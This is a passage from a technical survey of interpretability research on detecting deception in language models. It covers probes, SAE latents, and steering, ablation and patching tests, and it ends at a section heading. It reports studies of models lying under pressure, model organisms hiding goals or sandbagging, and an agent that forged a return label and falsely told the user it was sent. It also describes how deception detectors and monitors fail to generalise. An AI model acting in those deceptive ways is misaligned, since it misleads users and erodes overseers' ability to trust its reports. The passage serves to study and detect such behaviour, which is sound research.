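A probe trained on a simple pair of instructions can detect one kind of lie and fail on another, which suggests that it doesn't detect a general intent to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on ten sets of responses. With the original pair of instructions, the AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which a prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false about itself. It was only 0.374 on a set from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict facts they know, which means that the probe more often than not scored an honest response above a deceptive one.

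They then wrote 23 pairs of instructions for particular behaviours, including bluffing, evasion and concealment. A pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the score on the MASK set to 0.697. Across the ten sets, the original pair averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative 0.721. Choosing the best targeted pair for each set gave an average of 0.797. This last figure is optimistic because the pairs were chosen using the test results, although experiments on synthetic data suggested that similar gains are possible when the type of deception is known in advance. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should choose probes for the specific threats they expect.

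Kumar found an even worse failure to generalise in the largest Gemma 3 model. A probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 1.00 on them, but 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on MASK. Training on MASK instead gave 1.00 on MASK but 0.402 on instructed lies. Moving the probe to the layer that suited the new dataset did not help.

Kumar concludes from this that deception has no single direction in activation space. Part of his argument is weak, because it relies on the direction along which the activations vary most. That direction separates honest from deceptive responses poorly, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.80, but it need not be the most useful one. His ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. The probes' failures to transfer are better evidence that instructed lies and lies under pressure do not share a direction that these probes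 could find.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, examined whether a more elaborate probe or a different layer would help. They trained six types of probe and tested them on four kinds of lie by Mistral Small 3.1 24B. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression at two depths, next to an upper bound from a probe that they trained on half of each test set:

| Kind of lie | 20% of the way through the layers | 66% of the way | Upper bound at 66% |
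|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim about the model's own identity, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| A denial that the model knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| A wrong answer to a question with a harmful purpose | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| A denial that the model knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The more elaborate probes improved results only in some cases. The upper bounds show that something in the activations separates the two classes in every set, but this need not be deception. A probe trained on half of a set can use any regular difference between the lies and the honest responses. A probe that detected nothing would score about 0.5, so the one that scored 0.13 responded to something that was systematically stronger in the honest responses.

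Moustafa and colleagues also added examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the training data, and how well the probes did depended substantially on which of these they added. On Gemma 2 27B, probes trained on SAE latents performed about as well as probes trained on the original activations, so dividing the activations into latents did not by itself isolate a more general signal for deception.

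### Lies that the transcript cannot settle

A detector can catch many lies by comparing the model's answer with the rest of the conversation. In the laptop case, the stock record contradicts the answer. Lies are harder to catch when another model could say the same words truthfully. To study these cases, researchers build model organisms, which are models they train to have a known fault.

However, a model organism may not believe what its builders intended. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may believe this, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the relevant beliefs. They therefore trained 13 new ones, whose beliefs appear in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. One of them secretly believes the user is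 female. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it uses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender, but it writes in its reasoning that it knows and should deny it.

Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where 0.5 is again chance. The median for detectors that use activations or output probabilities was between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the new model organisms. The best of these detectors was a probe they trained on conversations ending in a question such as "Did you lie?". A language model that judged the chain of thought reached 0.82, but this comparison favours it, because Cooney and colleagues selected model organisms whose beliefs a reader could find in the chain of thought.

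The strongest opposing evidence comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). They aimed to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and did not address deceptive intent. They distinguish contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the conversation, from introspective ones, which can be identified only with knowledge of the model. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations and consists mainly of contextual falsehoods because these are easier to label.

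Much of the set is designed to block obvious shortcuts. A conversation contains an honest or a deceptive answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". If the first answer was false, "Yes" is a lie and "No" is the truth. If the first answer was true, it is the other way round. To classify the final reply as a lie or the truth, the probe has to combine the accuracy of the first answer with the reply, because neither a false first answer nor the word "Yes" is enough on its own.

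At test time, Hollinsworth and colleagues often ask such a question themselves, insert each possible reply in turn, and take the difference between the probe's scores for them. Some of their probes are simple classifiers, and others are small networks that combine information from many tokens and six layers.

The probes did well on three kinds of test that help show what they detect. The first used software agents told to carry out a hidden side task. On one benchmark, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text. The honest examples included steps from the same episodes before the agent had begun the side task. Those steps already contained the instruction, so a probe that recognised only the instruction would have flagged them too, which makes Kumar's explanation less likely here.

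The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. Except on the smallest model, every type of probe separated the most deceptive answers from the fully truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%. The false and true answers differ in wording, so a probe could partly be responding to the language of an official position.

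The third test came closer to isolating the model's knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight model organisms about hidden goals, only some of which they had. The AUROC for telling false denials from true ones was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight, 81% and 83% on two models with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 63% on a model that underperforms in mathematics. They also compared two models that denied the same goal, which only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts were structurally identical, so neither the topic nor the wording can explain why a probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%.

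Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, so probes trained on a larger and more varied dataset seem to have picked up a signal that earlier probes missed. The improvement is hard to quantify because one team reports balanced accuracy and the other AUROC. Hollinsworth and colleagues also removed unclear cases by keeping only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and the honest denials that it had not.

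The simplest baseline asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of the two replies, without using any activations. On the eight model organisms, its median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. The models could apparently recognise their own false statements when asked, and the probe may be detecting that recognition. A state that arises in response to a later question cannot have caused the original lie. It may draw on the same knowledge that helped to cause the lie, but the scores do not show this.

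### Latents with deception labels

An auditor using an SAE instead of a probe would probably start with latents whose labels mention deception. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a hidden-role game. The model plays the secret leader of a faction, and other players demand to know its allegiance before they vote. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

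DeLeeuw and colleagues examined Gemma 2 latents from a public collection of SAEs. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive in most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy was reliably active, and it could plausibly be active throughout any game with secret roles, even when a player answers honestly.

They then steered more than 100 latents related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B, turning each down as far as the tool allowed. The model kept lying about its role, and turning latents up did not stop it either. Steering sometimes changed the form of the lie and sometimes made the output incoherent. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method itself could affect the output.

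There were three exceptions. Suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent. Raising a latent for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Raising a latent for "People falling for deception or trickery" to its maximum could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. Like the effect of Anthropic's secrecy latent, this one occurred at an extreme value.

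Several explanations fit these results. The labels may be wrong, or absorption may have moved the information into more specific latents with other labels. The lie may also depend on many latents, so that suppressing one makes little difference. DeLeeuw and colleagues add that a latent for lying may also be involved in playing the game at all, so steering could have worked in some of the games with incoherent outputs. Their samples were small, between two and 30 games per model in the main comparison, and the prompt told the model to play "ruthlessly to win". The study is good evidence against trusting an automatic label, but weaker evidence that no latent caused the lies.

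DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success in an insider-trading scenario, where they analysed latents without relying on their labels. Activity across many latents separated responses in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. However, they did not compare lying with telling the truth. The most discriminating latents had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", which would be expected to distinguish a trade from a refusal even without deception.

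### The labelling problem

A test set can measure a detector of deception only if its labels are right and nothing else coincides with them. In the earlier example of a thousand laptop conversations, the model lies exactly when the shop's prompt contains an instruction to lie. A detector of the instruction, a detector of the model's own false statements and a detector of an aim to mislead would therefore all have an AUROC of 1, and more examples of the same kind would not distinguish them. Kumar could learn something about what his probes detected only because the models sometimes didn't follow their instructions.

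To separate these properties, researchers need to know what the model believed and intended in each case. Smith and colleagues use examples from existing tests to show how uncertain this can be. In one MASK scenario, a secret agent has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When they asked the model who would be most likely to write prompts from this benchmark, it commonly answered that an AI safety researcher would. Labelling the response "deceptive" would mean counting it as a lie, though the model may have treated the whole exchange as fiction.

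In another test, a prompt told Gemma 3 27B that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user build a bioweapon, and asked for a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting the plan. Smith and colleagues think the model was trying to refuse and follow the required format at the same time. In a third case, a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning, but did not keep to it as firmly when the prompt asked it to pretend. Telling Gemini that it was Qwen may have changed what it believed about itself, in which case its answer was not a lie.

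When a model writes out its plan to deceive in its chain of thought, researchers can label the example more reliably. But if every deceptive example in a test set contains such a plan, a detector can succeed by responding to words about deception. Smith and colleagues point out that the test would then not show whether the detector works on deception that the model doesn't put into words.

Training a belief into a model does not avoid the problem, since someone still has to check that the model holds it. Cooney and colleagues describe this as circular, because showing that a model believes something it denies is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies they can already detect in some setting.

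The uncertainty also affects how to interpret a detector's failures. One of the models in *Telling FIBS* steers customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only if the system prompt marks them as enterprise customers. The probe detected false denials of this goal with an AUROC of 99.7% for enterprise customers, but only 75% for free-tier customers, where it caught just 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free-tier customers, one that does not believe it has the goal.

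The researchers explain the result for the mathematics model in a similar way. When the conversation included an example of the model's hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose from 63% to 93%, which supports their view that the model was previously unaware of it. They also consulted activation oracles, networks that answer questions about another model's activations. Both explanations may be correct. But if researchers conclude from a low score that the model had no belief to detect, they need evidence from outside its activations. Otherwise, the test could never count against the detector.

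Another approach is to label behaviour without judging what the model believes. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares what software agents report to users with a record of what the agents saw and did. The benchmark has 477 tasks that put an agent under some pressure, such as a usage limit or a competing request, and each has a matching version without the pressure. In one task, the agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem, but another wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and told the user that it had sent the printable label.

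Under the labelling rules, an agent can know about a tool error only from the turn after the tool returns it. An agent that fails and says so is labelled honest. The labels distinguish explicit falsehoods from concealment, where the agent leaves out something it knew, and from equivocation, where it uses evasive wording. These rules give the labels a firmer basis than a guess about the agent's beliefs would, but Zhang and colleagues are clear that the labels concern observable reports and not the agent's subjective intent.

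Most of the agents were closed models, so Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained preliminary probes on its activations. GLM did not write the reports, so its activations can register the deception but cannot have caused it. The same is true of most of the FIBS training data, which came from other models or existing datasets.

### Control sets

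A test that includes the right controls can still rule out many candidates. The table shows the score a perfect detector of each property should give on seven sets of responses. The examples use the laptop shop again.

| Test set | Topic of lying | Someone else's lie | Instruction to deceive | Own statement represented as false | Aim to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest text about lying: the model explains the law on fraud | high | low | low | low | low |
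| Quoted lie: it correctly reports a previous seller's false claim | high | high | low | low | low |
| Disobeyed instruction: the prompt orders a lie, but it tells the truth | high | low | high | low | low |
| Honest mistake: it repeats an outdated stock record | low | low | low | low | low |
| Role-play: it writes a swindler's sales talk for a story | high | high | high | unclear | low |
| Unprompted deception: it calls an old battery new without being told to | low | low | low | high | high |
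| True but misleading answer: asked if the battery is new, it says only that it "works like new" | low | low | low | low | high |

Every column has a different pattern, so the sets together can separate properties that no single set could. A detector of plain factual error would score high on honest mistakes, so including them helps rule it out. The entry for role-play depends on whether a character's lines count as assertions. The last row falls outside the definition of deception used here, but it separates aiming to mislead from saying something known to be false.

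Existing studies cover parts of the table. In Kumar's study, many responses to the deceptive prompt disobeyed instructions. Earlier probes gave false alarms on fiction and role-play. *AgentDecept* includes honest failures and misleading omissions, and its return-label task included no instruction to lie. But the studies used different models and detectors, so they don't show the full pattern across the table's rows for any single model or detector. A convincing test would take all seven sets from the same model, match them for length, style and subject, and fix the detector and its threshold beforehand.

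Unprompted deception is the hardest kind to collect examples of, because the model must lie without being instructed to, and there must be independent evidence that it had the correct information. It also matters most, because a detector that works on instructed lies may not work on spontaneous ones, and when lies are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Even a detector that gives the right score on every dataset might be detecting a copy of the correct information that no later layer uses. Intervening on the model is the most direct way to check whether later layers use it.

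## Testing by intervention whether a feature causes deception

The three standard ways to intervene on a feature while the model runs are steering, ablation and activation patching. Each sets the feature to a different value, so each tests a different aspect of the feature's role.

### Three interventions

Let h be the activation at one layer and token, and let d be a direction of length 1 that may correspond to a deception feature. The feature's activity is f = h·d, which is how far the activation extends along d.

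Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model generates its answer:

h′ = h + αd

This raises f by α, or lowers it if α is negative. If a model that was answering honestly now lies, the added activity was sufficient to make it lie in that conversation.

Ablation removes the direction from the activation:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

Ablating a feature sets its value f to zero and leaves everything orthogonal to its direction d unchanged. If the model then stops telling a lie, the feature was necessary for that lie. Information about a property often lies along several directions, so an experimenter may have to remove every direction that a linear probe can use to detect it. Elazar and colleagues (2021) called this kind of test amnesic probing.

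Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose an auditor runs the laptop conversation twice, once with the shop's instruction to call every battery new and once with an instruction to describe it accurately. To patch only the direction d from the deceptive run into the honest one, the auditor computes

h′ = h_honest + (h_deceptive·d − h_honest·d)d

After the patch, the feature has the value it had in the deceptive run. If the model now lies, the feature mediates at least part of the natural effect, in which the shop's instruction changes the feature, which then changes the answer. The auditor can also patch the honest value into the deceptive run to see whether it stops the lie.

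A short calculation shows how the tests are related. Let δ be the difference between the two activations, h_deceptive − h_honest. Let g be the gradient of the answer, which gives the rise in the log odds of the false answer for a small step in each direction. For small changes, patching d has an effect of about

(δ·d) × (g·d)

Patching measures the product of how far the feature moves between the two runs and how strongly the later layers respond to it. Probing finds a direction in which the movement is large compared with the feature's ordinary variation, but doesn't measure the later layers' response. Steering measures only that response, because the experimenter chooses the size of the movement, α.

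A direction can therefore be excellent for detection and useless for steering, or the reverse. The formula also shows that patching can miss a feature that causes deception. The sales-target feature described earlier is equally active in honest and deceptive answers, so its first factor is zero and patching it has no effect. Ablating it could still reveal that the lies depend on it.

### What else can change an answer

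A steered feature may take a value it never has in normal use, as Anthropic's secrecy latent did when it made Claude plan a lie. Strong steering can also make a model incoherent. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) pushed Gemma 2 2B so far along one direction that it kept repeating "Paris". The same steering coefficient can be mild in one model and severe in another. The strength that worked in Gemma was 21% of the length of a typical late-layer activation, but in Qwen 2.5 1.5B it was only 2%.

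An experimenter can reduce this problem by measuring f during ordinary honest and deceptive answers and keeping the steered value within that range. Steering at several strengths gives a dose-response curve. If the feature has the proposed role, raising f should produce more deception, at least up to a point, and lowering it should produce less. Ratings of coherence and the model's performance on unrelated text help show at what strengths the curve stops being meaningful.

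Some behaviours are so fragile that almost any change to the activations stops them. The usual control is therefore to repeat the intervention with random directions of the same length. This control is stronger when the experimenter tries more random directions. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, compared a direction for empathy with 12 random ones and found that it had a larger effect than any of them. A direction with no special role would have the largest effect of the 13 about 8% of the time.

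Ablation can miss a feature that helps cause deception. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a finding by McGrath and colleagues that later components of a language model can take over when an experimenter removes an earlier one. Suppose the laptop model has two routes to the false answer, and the second becomes active only when the first fails. Removing only one route would leave the lie in place, so the auditor would have to remove both to see any effect.

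Zero may also be the wrong value for the comparison. If f is about 3 in honest answers and 5 in deceptive ones, setting it to 0 puts the model in a state that occurs in neither. Setting it to 3 is a better test of whether the difference in f contributes to deception.

An intervention can also produce a different kind of deception from the one being studied. Adding a direction for deception might make the model write in the voice of a fictional liar, or behave as if its prompt had told it to lie. The direction would have caused the false statements, but the model might never enter that state when it deceives a real customer. Reading the outputs can reveal obvious role-play, but it is harder to rule out that the direction works like an instruction to lie.

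### When patching one direction misleads

Patching a whole activation seems safer than steering because it uses values from a real run. But if the experimenter copies only one direction, the result can be a state that neither run contained.

Makelov and colleagues explain this with two directions at right angles. The first, which they call disconnected, differs between the runs but does not affect any later layer. The second, which they call dormant, could change the answer but has the same value in both runs. Patching either direction alone does not change the answer, but patching a direction halfway between them does.

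In the laptop case, let the first number in each pair be a copy of the shop's instruction that no later layer reads, and let the second be a dormant feature that would make the model say "yes". The activation is (0, 0) in the honest run and (1, 0) in the deceptive run. The direction halfway between the two is

v = (1, 1)/√2

The difference between the runs has a component of 1/√2 along v, so patching v into the honest run adds (1/√2)v, and the activation becomes (½, ½). The dormant feature is now ½, although it was 0 in both runs. If the later layers respond to it, the model may lie, and the experimenter will think that v carries the instruction.

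Patching the whole activation reveals the mistake, because it produces (1, 0), which leaves the dormant feature at 0 and the answer unchanged. The remaining direction, (1, −1)/√2, has an equal and opposite effect that cancels the effect of v.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. The direction they found seemed to carry the position of a name, but earlier work had found that its layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They do not reject DAS, because they also used it to find a direction elsewhere in the model that held up under further tests.

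One could also describe the example as two real features whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the mathematics allows this description. But their results suggest that such a direction exists in nearly every layer of a certain type that lies between two communicating parts of a model, and they find it implausible that the model uses a cancelling pair in all of them. Wu and colleagues dispute the interpretation in terms of a dormant pathway, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*

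Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a check that does not require settling this dispute. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching parts of an activation at right angles to each other add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. So patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the remaining parts have the opposite effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS's median score was two to three times that of patching the whole activation.

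The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so it tends to find directions with a larger effect than the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of switching the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. An auditor who finds a "deception direction" with twice the effect of the whole activation should therefore not assume it is a purer form of the feature. The excess needs an explanation, but it does not prove that the direction is an artefact, because two real features can oppose each other.

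### Steering spontaneous lies

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, used probes and steering to study lies by Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it a reason to. Luikham calls lies in response to the second kind spontaneous. In one such prompt, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a machine injured a worker after its guard failed, and reporting this would bring heavy fines. The user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. Another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, scored the steered and unsteered responses from 0 to 100 for fabrication (stating something false) and for omission.

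Probes trained on the spontaneous cases had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on the tokens of the response. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer, their accuracy was only 0.53, close to chance. Luikham also computed directions at both positions by subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one, and scaled them all to the same length. The directions from the last prompt token generally steered best. These are the average fabrication scores on the spontaneous prompts, where the score without steering was 6.2:

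| Direction from the last prompt token | α = −1 | α = +0.5 | α = +1 | α = +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.3 | 61.4 | 84.8 | 78.7 |
| Spontaneous deception | 3.6 | 36.2 | 45.9 | 29.0 |
| Range of six random directions | 4.1–10.5 | 4.2–7.1 | 3.9–7.3 | 3.4–7.4 |

The two factors in the patching formula help explain how a direction can steer well even where a probe finds almost nothing. A probe needs the difference between the honest and deceptive groups to be large compared with the variation within each group. Steering can work without this, because scaling the direction discards the size of the difference. A small average difference may lie along a direction to which the later layers respond strongly, and steering then moves the model much further along it than the prompts did. If so, the model's spontaneous lies need not depend on that direction.

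The random directions left the score close to 6.2, so an arbitrary disturbance cannot explain the increase. The effect also grew with steering strength up to α = 1. Beyond that strength, the results became erratic. At α = 1.5, the coherence rating for the spontaneous direction fell to 68 out of 100. At α = −1.5, a direction from the response tokens raised the fabrication score to 35.8, although steering away from deception should have lowered it.

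The instructed direction is the difference between prompts that order the model to fabricate and prompts that order it to be honest. Adding it may have much the same effect as ordering the model to fabricate. The score of 84.8 therefore shows that Llama has a state sufficient for fabrication, but not that this state is active when the model lies without instructions.

Suppressing a direction comes closer to answering the auditor's question. Because the model rarely fabricated without steering, Luikham took the spontaneous cases that scored at least 50 and counted how many fell below 50 at α = −1. Suppressing the instructed direction turned 96.55% of them honest, compared with 86.2% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for six random directions. The first two percentages fit 28 and 25 out of 29 cases, and Luikham acknowledges that the sample is small.

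Pushing the model's activations in random directions stopped ten of the 29 lies, even though those directions have no particular connection with honesty. Without this control, an experimenter who got the same result with a candidate feature might have concluded that the feature causes deception.

The 35% is probably due in part to how Luikham selected the cases. They all started above the threshold, so the count could include changes towards honesty but not changes towards deception. Over the full set of prompts, at least one random direction raised the average fabrication score, to 10.5, so it must have made some other answers more deceptive. Counting both kinds of change would be fairer.

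The gap between 35% and 96.55% is still large, but random directions of the same length are an imperfect control because they disrupt the model less. Luikham measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. It was 4.81 without steering, at most 5.21 with the random directions and 7.28 with the instructed direction. This greater disruption could explain some of the additional changes to honesty, but it is unlikely to explain most of them, because the answers stayed fully coherent and steering in the opposite direction produced more fabrication.

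Negative steering also differs from ablation. Subtracting the instructed direction pushes the model towards its state after an order to be honest, and such an order might prevent a lie regardless of its cause. An experimenter could test whether the spontaneous lies depended on this direction by setting the feature to the value it usually has in honest answers. Luikham's experiments did not include ablation or patching.

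For omission, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect on these prompts. It raised the score from 49.7 to 87.8 or lowered it to 14.0, while the instructed direction raised it to 75.5 or lowered it to 17.4. The instructed direction's stronger effect may therefore be specific to fabrication. The study covers only one model and uses scenarios written by another language model. A human rater agreed with the judge on 85% of fabrication labels and 82% of omission labels, but agreement fell to 73% at the strongest steering.

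### A perfect detector that steers poorly

Galeone and colleagues compared detection and control in Gemma 2 2B by asking the model about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model could refuse to answer or make something up. A made-up answer is not necessarily deceptive, because the model may not represent it as false, but the experiment shows how much detection and control can differ.

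From the fifth layer onwards, a linear probe separated questions about invented things from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. One SAE latent was active on 88% of the invented names and on none of the real ones. Multiplying its activity by up to 50 changed no refusals, although its label would probably have been something like "unknown entity" and an auditor might have expected it to trigger them. Switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished the two groups also had no effect on behaviour.

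Galeone and colleagues then built a refusal direction from the model's output weights. They averaged the weights for words that typically begin a refusal, such as "cannot", and subtracted the average for words that begin an ordinary answer, such as "Yes". They built a detecting direction the same way, from cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and confident ones such as "The".

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For these two, it was 0.12. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.02 for Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so these directions were related, but only weakly. The exact value must depend partly on the choice of words, since "I" and "The" were on both lists. A detecting direction computed from activations instead of chosen words had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

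Control did not fail as completely as the paper's title suggests. Pushing the model along the word-based detecting direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, without causing it to refuse any real questions. Pushing it along the direction computed from activations made made-up answers more common.

Rotating the word-based direction by 15 degrees towards refusal raised refusals from 13% to 60% on a harder set of questions about subtle inventions, such as a treaty with a plausible name. However, Galeone and colleagues do not report results for the unrotated direction on that set. In an earlier comparison with only 20 invented names, the model refused 85% of the time with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, so the rotation may have contributed little.

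The result for output format was very different. Gemma normally puts markers around JSON, a format for structured data, so that it displays as code. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output weights for the marker from those for the opening brace that starts plain JSON. The resulting direction separated answers with markers from answers without them. Adding it removed the markers every time, which none of 100 random directions did.

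This direction comes from the two tokens the model has to choose between, so it unsurprisingly controls the choice. In the laptop conversation, a direction for "yes" over "no" could both detect and control the false answer without representing anything about deception.

Galeone and colleagues found that a detecting direction's cosine with the controlling direction does not predict whether the detecting direction will also steer. When they built a format detector from activations, its cosine was close to chance, much as it was for invented names, even though format is easy to control. Across four models, the cosine for invented names was always between 0.12 and 0.20, but Gemma 2 2B usually made up an answer while Llama 3.2 1B always refused.

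Part of the reason is that many directions can detect the same thing. Two of their detectors for invented names were both close to perfect, yet the cosine between them was only 0.11. Format differed because the direction that controlled it was also an almost perfect detector of it, whereas the refusal direction detected invented names with an AUROC of only about 0.7. An experimenter cannot know which direction controls a behaviour without intervening.

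### Similar gaps for other properties

Other studies from 2026 found similar gaps between detection and control, although some are smaller than they first appear. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotion in models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a probe detected emotion best at the final layer, but steering towards joy at that layer raised a classifier's average probability of joy by only 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction.

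Steering at four earlier layers raised the probability by 0.55, which Wang and colleagues describe as about 26 times as effective as steering at the final layer, though this compares four layers with one. Steering only at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, with a margin of error that just included zero. The weak effect at the final layer still makes sense, because no later layers remain to respond to the change. An auditor who steers only where a probe scores best could therefore miss a cause.

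In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish prompts asking for an explanation for a PhD researcher from prompts asking for one for a five-year-old. In the two largest Qwen models, the probes were almost perfect, but steering along their directions had almost no effect. Steering for other properties did work and, in one model, for instance, shortened the answers by 28%.

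Li and colleagues conclude that the models encode the audience but don't use that information. But they also report that their paired prompts measurably changed the models' output. If the prompts about audience also changed it, some activations must have carried that information to the answer. The probe may have found a direction that the later layers don't use. The steering may also have been too weak, since Li and colleagues tested only strengths of −1 and +1.

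*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports a null result over a wider range of steering strengths. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguished gains and losses on paper from those already settled, a difference that affects how much risk people take. Steering along this direction at five strengths did not change the model's median bet. The average bet changed slightly, but reversing the sign of the steering did not reverse that change. Steering sometimes broke the required answer format, but the pattern was the same when they analysed only correctly formatted answers.

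### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In one case, researchers told the two roles apart. Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could represent either the harm or the decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 at two token positions, the last token of the user's request and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the model responds.

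The models' mistakes were the most informative cases. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it refused, which suggests that activations at this position tracked harm. Its activations at the second position resembled those for harmless requests it accepted, which suggests that activations there tracked refusal.

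Zhao and colleagues took a direction from each position and added it to harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. An experimenter who measured only refusals might have concluded that the two directions did the same thing.

A further test used a task in which the two directions should have different effects. After a harmless request, the prompt asked whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model switch to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change how the model judges the request, while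 the refusal direction seems to make it more likely to produce words of refusal.

Further training also separated recognising harm from refusing. Zhao and colleagues trained the models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed.

A similar design might work for deception. Suppose an experimenter inserts a false statement about the battery as the laptop model's previous answer, then asks the model whether that answer was accurate. The honest reply is "No". Subtracting a direction that represents falsity should make the model treat the statement as true and reply "Yes", whereas subtracting a direction that produces lies should leave the reply at "No". Adding the falsity direction should leave the reply at "No", whereas adding the direction that produces lies should change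 it to "Yes". The test could distinguish the two directions even if both changed how often the model lied in ordinary conversations.

### What each outcome allows an auditor to conclude

On its own, a failed intervention shows only that changing this direction, at these layers and strengths, did not change this measure of behaviour. Other copies of the feature may have taken its place, or the behaviour may depend on several directions together. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that steering along one direction did not change how a model handled an error they had inserted into its reasoning, but steering along eight directions changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had carried the error through to a wrong answer.

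The measure of behaviour may also be too coarse. Jisun steered models towards showing a better understanding of another person's feelings, and the scores stayed flat. But the classifier that gave the scores could not reliably tell apart the two responses in each of 16 pairs written to differ in exactly this way, so the flat scores do not show that steering had no effect.

A null result is stronger evidence if the same method can change some other behaviour. DeLeeuw and colleagues, for example, could stop a model from mentioning bananas but not from lying. The experimenter should also show that the measure would have detected a modest drop in deception. If ablation and patching then have no effect either, even after the experimenter removes likely copies of the feature, it is reasonable to treat the feature as recognising deception without causing it in the conversations tested.

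Successful steering shows that later layers can respond to a direction by producing or preventing deception, but it does not show that they do so without intervention. Successful ablation, with suitable controls, shows that a lie depended on the direction, though the direction could still contain something more general that the model needed to answer the question at all. Patching comes closest to the definition of a causing feature because both values of the feature come from the model's own runs. Patching the whole activation for comparison then provides a check against dormant pathways.

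Suppose the auditor replaces the latent's value in the laptop conversation with its value from a matched honest run. If the model then replies that the battery is the original one, and intervening on control directions rarely has this effect, the auditor can say that the latent's activity helped cause the lie. The latent might still represent the shop's instruction rather than the falsity of the claim, and the experiment does not show how the latent changed the answer.

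## Tracing how later computation uses a feature

Patching shows whether one latent affected an answer, but a dictionary may contain millions of latents, and testing each one requires another run of the model. Attribution estimates the effects of all of them at once. It can also estimate how much one latent contributed to another, which lets researchers trace a path through the latents from the prompt to the answer.

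### Activity multiplied by gradient

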